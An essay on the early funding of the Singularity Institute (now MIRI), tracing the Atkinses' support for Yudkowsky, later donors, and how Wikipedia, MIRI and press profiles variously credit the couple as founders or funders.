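The institute's Form 990 returns will show little about the housing, because a charity does not count the free use of property as a contribution on the form. They may not identify the Atkinses either, since a public charity can withhold its donors' names from the public copy. If the couple paid Yudkowsky directly, the money would not appear in the returns. His question about the paperwork makes direct payment less likely, because he evidently expected the institute to pay him.

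Brandon Reinhart's 2011 study of the returns, *SIAI—An Examination*, begins with 2002 because he had no data for the two earlier years. He found mistakes in the later returns. The institute reported about $95,000 in hand at the start of 2006, but its previous return implied about $165,000. Reinhart thought the institute had left some of its 2005 spending out of the calculation, and he found no sign of missing money. Even if the early returns were available, it would be worth checking each year's figures against the next.

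### Why the main fund could not pay Yudkowsky

Because Yudkowsky was also a director, the institute's own rule let it pay him only from gifts that donors had released to the fellowship fund. All other donations went into the main fund.

This is why Brian could write that the main fund was still growing while the institute's only official researcher was about to lose his income. Without the rule, the board could have paid him from general donations. Instead, Yudkowsky had to ask donors to state that their money was for the fellowship.

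The rule protected donors who did not want their money to pay one of the institute's directors. It made little difference to the Atkinses, who knew what they were funding. But it made the fellowship fragile, because the post depended on a separate fund, and most of that money came from one couple.

The institute stated in its tax returns that no "public funds" had gone into Yudkowsky's grants, probably meaning the general donations in its main fund. It can't have meant that only directors were paying, because the Atkinses had stopped paying by the end of 2002 and the institute later asked the public to contribute to his pay. It may have dropped the rule against using those donations in 2006, when it began reporting his pay as a salary, but the reporting change doesn't prove that.

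### Did funding double every year?

The 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute gives a much rosier account of 2002. It calls that year the institute's best yet, "with funding levels doubling every year since the inception of the organization", but cites no figures and does not mention that the fellowship lost its main source of money in November.

The institute was founded in July 2000, so doubling every year until 2002 means only two increases. The first would have been easy because the institute existed for only five months of 2000. At the same monthly rate, the Atkinses' stipend alone would have risen from about $10,000 that year to $24,000 in 2001. The institute also began accepting donations from the public only in April 2001, when Yudkowsky announced its tax exemption.

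The institute filed a short return for 2002, Form 990-EZ, which was limited to organisations with gross receipts below $100,000 and total assets below $250,000. If the institute's income doubled again that year, it must have been under $50,000 in 2001.

The Atkinses gave an estimated $24,000 in 2001, well within that limit. They gave only about $20,000 in 2002 because they stopped in the autumn. To double from at least $24,000, the institute's income had to reach at least $48,000, so other people must have given $28,000 or more. That is plausible, since the institute had at least one other major donor and Brian said its main fund was still receiving gifts.

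So the Wikipedia claim could be true, although only the second increase would matter much. If it is true, the Atkinses provided less than half of the institute's cash income in 2002, though they were still paying for its most important post.

### Getting by after 2002

Yudkowsky thought his chances with foundations had improved, because he could offer them a specific project that needed money at once. Hal Finney asked what the project was. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *The nature of academia* that it was the fellowship itself, which had a clear budget and could start immediately.

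He still expected little from the large foundations. He thought their interests were too narrow for an unusual project like his, their grants would take many months to arrive, and their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to one another. The one good prospect he named was the Ashoka Foundation, and he had already asked someone to consider nominating him. Otherwise he hoped for a small foundation whose founders could decide quickly or, most likely, an individual donor.

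Finney suggested that Yudkowsky list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with his goals and set new goals for the next 12 to 24 months, because anyone considering funding him would want to see this. Finney also urged him to get a degree, which would make him more credible and help him find funding.

Yudkowsky answered only the second suggestion. He pointed out that Eric Drexler had earned a doctorate and that, as far as he could tell, it had not helped Drexler at all against critics of nanotechnology. He expected sceptics of his own work would likewise find something else to complain about. He thought a doctorate would be convenient but not worth four or eight years, and that the institute could recruit somebody who already had one.

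Finney's first suggestion was sound, whatever the merits of a degree. The Atkinses had good reason to trust Yudkowsky because they knew him and shared his aims, but a new donor would have had to judge the fellowship by its results.

The stopgap gift, worth about $8,000 at the old rate, would have run out at the end of February 2003. It is unclear who paid for the fellowship over the following year. Yudkowsky was still working on the institute's plans at the end of April, when, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he told SL4 that it needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract them. Reinhart found that the institute also made grants to him in 2003. Yudkowsky may have used some of his savings as well.

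There is better evidence for the spring of 2004. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, thanked the donors for March and April by name. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Two people made one-off gifts of $200 each, and five others gave a combined $280 a month. If all five gave in both months, the institute received $9,160, about three quarters of it from Evans. The monthly gifts would have covered only a seventh of Yudkowsky's old stipend, even if every donor had let the institute use them for that. Evans later became one of the institute's largest donors, giving at least $500,000 in total.

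The institute was also planning a challenge grant to give Yudkowsky what Emerson called a "subsistence salary". It wanted major donors to pledge $10,000 in matching funds, and then planned to spend 90 days raising the same amount from everyone else. Jason Joachim, one of the monthly donors, made the first pledge, of $2,000. All the campaign's donors knew the money was for Yudkowsky, so it suited the fellowship rule well.

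The challenge ran from July to October 2004 and raised $35,000, more than planned. This figure comes from the 2005 Wikipedia text, which does not make clear whether it includes the matching money. Nearly two years after the Atkinses stopped paying, a group of donors had given enough to support Yudkowsky for about 13 months, by his estimate of $32,000 a year.

By then the institute had more people to support. According to the Wikipedia article, Emerson was the institute's second full-time employee when he became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov was hired full time in August 2005. Small donors could fund a modest stipend for one researcher, but a staff of three needed a larger and steadier income.

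### Peter Thiel and the donors of 2007

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who then ran the investment firm Clarium Capital, matched donations to the institute up to a limit of $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. Donors reached the limit, so the institute raised $200,000 in two months. Thiel's half alone was more than the estimated value of everything the Atkinses had given for the fellowship, including the housing.

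The Atkinses had mainly paid for one man's living expenses. By contrast, the institute intended to use the proceeds of the Thiel campaign to hire more full-time staff, add another full-time research fellow and organise the Singularity Summit, a conference held at Stanford University that May, according to the 2011 Wikipedia copy *Singularity Institute*.

The tax returns also suggest that the institute was growing. It filed the short form for 2002, 2003 and 2004 but the full Form 990 for 2005, probably because its receipts had passed $100,000.

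Thiel gave another $125,000 in 2007, according to Reinhart. That year Robert F. Zahra Jr gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. The three gifts totaled $323,000, about six times the Atkinses' estimated cash support over 27 months. Thiel's $125,000 alone would have paid for the original fellowship for more than five years.

Yudkowsky's pay rose too. The return for 2009 lists $95,000, but he explained that the payroll company had mistakenly included an extra month. Without it, he earned roughly $88,000 a year, more than three and a half times the stipend the Atkinses had provided. His real gain was smaller, because he had lost the free housing and moved to an expensive part of California. Still, the increase shows how cheaply the institute had employed a full-time researcher in its first years.

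### How much the institute depended on them

The institute probably depended on the Atkinses most heavily before it began accepting public donations in April 2001. Yudkowsky had asked for a wealthy backer in *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000, and there is no evidence that anyone except Brian had offered him regular support by the time the institute was incorporated. A few thousand dollars in legal fees could have created an institute on paper, but the couple's money also allowed someone to work there full time.

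Yudkowsky used that time to write. In May 2001 he released *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, on how to design a self-improving AI. The first full version of *Creating Friendly AI* followed in June. In April 2002 he completed a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which the 2005 Wikipedia text still described as the most detailed public version of the institute's theory of AI.

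Yudkowsky would probably have written some of this anyway. He had published the first version of his earlier design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in 1998, and had already written *The Plan to Singularity*, a long work. But he had warned in the plan that, without funding, his work on the project would soon become "very part-time". He was asking for money when he wrote that, so he had a reason to sound pessimistic. Still, without the Atkinses, he would probably have published fewer books and papers, and published them later.

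The institute's survival after November 2002 shows that it could outlast the loss of its first backers. Reinhart found that it took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008. But money in the main fund could not pay Yudkowsky, so a surplus there in 2003 would have kept the institute open without keeping its researcher at work. To keep working, he needed money from the stopgap donor, from whoever paid for the 2003 grants, and perhaps from his own savings.

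The institute might not have managed without the Atkinses at the beginning. The people who later replaced them were supporting an organisation that already had tax exemption, volunteers and several long publications. In July 2000 it had none of these, apart from the texts Yudkowsky had written on his own. The post was also cheap enough for a few enthusiasts to take over its funding, partly because Yudkowsky was willing to live on so little.

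The institute continued to rely on a few large donors after the Atkinses ended their support. In 2011, Reinhart found that Thiel and several others provided most of its revenue. He warned that its reserves would not cover a year's spending and that it would have to cut back if it lost a significant share of its donations.

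## How later accounts credit or omit the Atkinses

Most reference works that describe the founding mention the Atkinses, but they differ on whether the couple were founders or only donors. MIRI, as the institute is now called, still credits them as founders. Wikipedia once did too, but now credits them only with funding, and other sites have copied it. Magazine writers often credit Yudkowsky alone.

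### Wikipedia's three versions

The November 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article *Yudkowsky* lists Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as the founders. It does not mention Sabine, although it names four outside advisers, a volunteer coordinator and the man who set up a Canadian branch. It also links to the articles of incorporation, which should have listed Sabine if she was an incorporator, as the institute's early "About" page stated. She was still using the name Stoeckel then, so the Wikipedia editor may not have realised who she was.

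The 2005 text doesn't mention Brian's money either. It presents him as someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that people could build a self-improving AI within a few decades, and describes the institute's donors only as transhumanists and futurists.

By April 2011 Sabine's name had been added. That month's copy of *Singularity Institute* credits the founding to Yudkowsky and "Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins". The plural is probably a mistake, since Brian had founded and sold an internet company, while Sabine was a foreign-language correspondent. An editor seems to have added her name and applied Brian's occupation to both of them.

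The 2011 sentence had citations to newspaper articles for the founding year and for Yudkowsky, but none for the Atkinses. Since July 2010, the article had carried a banner with a request for more references and a warning that editors might remove unsourced claims.

The article stopped listing the couple as founders some time in the next seven years. An undated later copy credits Yudkowsky with founding the institute "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins", and its opening sentence names only him as the founder. The copy probably shows the article as it stood on about 27 August 2018. That is the latest access date in its references, and five sources that have no access date in the copy have one of 28 August 2018 in the late-2026 version.

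The phrase was still there in late 2026, though the article had become inconsistent about Yudkowsky's role. Its introduction called him a co-founder, its summary box called him the founder, and its history section still said he had founded the institute with the couple's money.

### Where "with funding from" came from

The new wording probably came from *MIRI* (2015), an article published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to the article, Yudkowsky founded MIRI, which was "initially funded by Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins".

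Wikipedia cites this Future of Life Institute article for its founding sentence and shares other details with it. The article called Yudkowsky "largely self-educated", and the 2018 copy of the Wikipedia page has "mostly self-educated". The article also quoted Luke Muehlhauser, whom it described as MIRI's executive director, as saying that the institute "was founded to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". The 2018 copy likewise gives acceleration as the original purpose, whereas the 2011 copy gave it as developing safe AI. Wikipedia's founding sentence also cites articles in the *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times*, so some of the shared details may have come from them.

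The Future of Life Institute may have taken its description of the couple from Wikipedia. If so, its writer turned them from founders into funders, and a Wikipedia editor then cited the result as an outside source. The description matches the 2011 copy word for word, including the probable mistake about Sabine's occupation. The shared mistake is good evidence of copying, but the phrase in both could have come from somewhere else, such as the Singularity Institute's website.

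The date of Wikipedia's rewrite is less certain. An editor checked several of the article's references on 12 October 2015, the day the Future of Life Institute published its piece, and could have rewritten the sentence then. Summer 2018 is more likely, because editors checked many references that July and August, including the *Financial Times* article cited for the founding.

The editor's reason is unknown. Wikipedia prefers independent published sources to an organisation's account of itself, and the claim that the couple were founders had no citation in 2011. An editor tidying the references could easily have replaced it with the only version that had a source, without considering whether the Atkinses were founders.

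### MIRI's history and its donor lists

The history on MIRI's website in 2026 begins by saying that Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 "along with Brian and Sabine Atkins". The institute's early "About" page also credits all three.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's main donor list has 12 donors who have each given at least $500,000, including three anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Atkinses gave far less, so they are not on it.

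The Atkinses are also missing from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a much longer list of donors who have given $5,000 or more and want recognition, last updated in April 2026. Their estimated $54,000 in cash would put them 21st among the past contributors, between Henrik Jonsson ($54,524) and Misha Gurevich ($52,370). Brandon Reinhart, who analysed the institute's tax returns, is on the list with $50,050.

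The Atkinses may not have wanted to be listed. MIRI asks donors who qualify and want recognition to get in touch, so it could easily leave off people who never do. Its records of the first years may also be incomplete, or some of the couple's support may never have gone through the institute's accounts.

Robert F. Zahra Jr, another early donor and one of the largest of 2007, is not on the list under his own name either. Edwin Evans, Mikko Rauhala and Jason Joachim, whom the institute thanked for gifts in the spring of 2004, do appear. The list gives only a total for each donor, so they may be there because of later gifts. The list is therefore a poor guide to who funded the institute at the beginning.

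### Copies of Wikipedia and other reference pages

Other sites have repeated Wikipedia's version. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations, reproduces the article, including the phrase "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins". Longterm Wiki, a reference site that covers AI risk, uses the same phrase and credits Wikipedia.

Longterm Wiki seems to have taken its account of the founding from Wikipedia, though it probably had a better source available. Its description of MIRI as the first organisation "to advocate for and work on" the problem of superintelligent AI seems to come from the MIRI page that names all three founders, where the wording is almost identical.

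In 2024, Google's information panel on MIRI dropped the couple and listed Yudkowsky as the only founder, next to a description from Wikipedia. Wikipedia had by then moved the Atkinses from founders to early funders, and panels like this have no space for early funders.

Two reference pages, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and one on the EA Forum, still name all three founders, listing Brian first, then Sabine, then Yudkowsky. The order is alphabetical, but it also matches the institute's early "About" page, which the timeline quotes and the EA Forum may have used.

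| Account | Brian Atkins | Sabine Atkins |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's early "About" page | Incorporator | Incorporator |
| Wikipedia, November 2005: *Yudkowsky* | Founder | Absent |
| Wikipedia, April 2011: *Singularity Institute* | Founder | Founder |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2015 | Funder | Funder |
| Wikipedia, about August 2018 | Funder | Funder |
| Wikipedia, late 2026 | Funder | Funder |
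| LittleSis | Funder | Funder |
| Longterm Wiki | Funder | Funder |
| Google's information panel, 2024 | Absent | Absent |
| *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | Founder | Founder |
| EA Forum | Founder | Founder |
| MIRI's history, 2026 | Founder | Founder |
| MIRI's donor lists, 2026 | Absent | Absent |

The number of rows in each category means little because so many of these accounts depend on one another. The pages that call both Atkinses founders mostly follow the institute, and the pages that call them funders mostly follow Wikipedia or the article it cites, so there may be only two separate accounts. The institute's account is the better one because it comes from the people involved. The institute has an interest in the matter, but it has no obvious reason to falsely credit two extra people as founders.

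### Profiles of Yudkowsky

Journalists usually mention the founding when writing about Yudkowsky. Time's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls him one of the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators intend, and says "he founded" the Singularity Institute. The magazine Arc also uses the phrase "he founded" in its account of a precocious teenager who wanted to save the world.

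The New Statesman (2025) comes closer to crediting other people. It says Yudkowsky's paper *Coding a Transhuman AI* won him the attention of "enough collaborators to found" the institute in Atlanta, but does not name them in that sentence. It also mistakenly places the online forum Less Wrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, before the paper and the institute.

The New Statesman could still be right that the paper brought in supporters, since Yudkowsky released a new version in May 2000 and Brian was backing his research by early June. But the timing is weak evidence, because Brian had been on the Extropians list since at least December 1998, which gave him plenty of time to read Yudkowsky's other work.

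These three profiles are weak evidence that the press ignores the Atkinses, because a profile can leave the couple out of its sentence about the founding and still mention them elsewhere. But a reader who relied on that sentence alone would not learn who they were.

*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a contributor's page on Edge, a website for essays about science and ideas, is more generous in calling him a "co-founder" of MIRI, but it does not name the others and gives the founding year as 2001 instead of 2000. Contributors often supply these biographies themselves. If Yudkowsky did, he was not claiming to have founded the institute alone.

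### Why the credit varies

Whether an account credits the Atkinses seems to depend mostly on its subject. Writers describing the organisation have to explain where it came from, and nearly all the pages about MIRI mention the couple. Writers describing Yudkowsky need the institute only as a step in his life, so "he founded" is enough. Critics can also put him at the centre. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a critical history of the community around Yudkowsky, has sections called "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Such a history has Yudkowsky as its obvious main character, but the headings do not settle whether Duncan credits the Atkinses.

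The evidence for copying is even better, because Longterm Wiki credits Wikipedia and LittleSis reproduces its text. Copying explains why so many pages call the couple funders, but not why a writer would leave them out, since anyone who copied Wikipedia's history section after 2018 would have copied their names too. A writer who read only the opening sentence of the 2018 version would have learned that Yudkowsky founded the institute, but nothing about the Atkinses. Some of the profiles may omit them for this reason, but there is no direct evidence of it.

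The 2005 text of the Wikipedia article does not mention the Atkinses' financial support, though they had stopped paying only three years earlier and people close to the institute should still have remembered it. By 2018, after Peter Thiel and others had given much larger sums, the article credited the couple only for their money. This history doesn't fit well with the idea that people forgot the couple's money because it ended early and later donors gave far more. The small size of their gifts does explain their absence from MIRI's main donor list, but not from the longer one.

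The couple also published very little. Yudkowsky wrote books and papers that journalists could read and quote, while the Atkinses mostly left messages in email list archives. This probably made them easier to overlook, but that is hard to test because no third founder had a similar role and a large body of writing.

Only the 2005 Wikipedia text credits Brian and omits Sabine. Every other account in the table treats the two alike, so there is little evidence that writers omit her more often than him. The Wikipedia omission may reflect a real difference in visibility, since Brian argued in public about the institute's plans and Sabine seldom did. Later writers gave her equal credit but little individual attention, even attributing Brian's occupation to her.

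### Who counts as a founder

There is a reasonable case for naming Yudkowsky alone. He had set out the idea in *The Plan to Singularity* months before the institute was incorporated. The institute existed to carry out his ideas, and he did its research. Another wealthy sympathiser could in principle have taken Brian's place, but nobody else on the list offered a similar plan.

Business usage also supports this view. Brian had experience as an angel investor, and people do not normally call angel investors founders, even when they join a company's board. On this view, Wikipedia's "with funding from" describes the Atkinses correctly.

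But an angel investor typically joins an existing company. According to the institute's early "About" page, the Atkinses helped to incorporate it, and both were directors within weeks. A nonprofit needs directors, and Yudkowsky, the institute's first researcher, could not have worked full time for long without an income. He had wanted a rich backer since 1996, and Brian seems to have been the first to support him regularly. Brian therefore looks much less replaceable.

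Yudkowsky's own use of the word "founder" in 2000 also counts against naming him as the only one. In his plan, the founder was the person who would run the institute, a job he did not want. Nobody had yet taken that job, so his usage does not make Brian or Sabine the founder, but it shows that he distinguished thinking of the institute from getting it started.

Sabine's claim to be a founder depends more on the formal record, because there is little evidence of what she did. Her claim is the weakest of the three if founding an organisation means having the idea or supplying most of the money, but it is as good as her husband's if founding means taking part in the incorporation and accepting responsibility as a director.

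MIRI's current wording credits the founders well. It names Yudkowsky first, which reflects his larger part in the institute's ideas and research, and counts both Atkinses as founders. Its main weakness is that it omits their funding. "Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also funded his work" would be more accurate than Wikipedia's version and hardly any longer.
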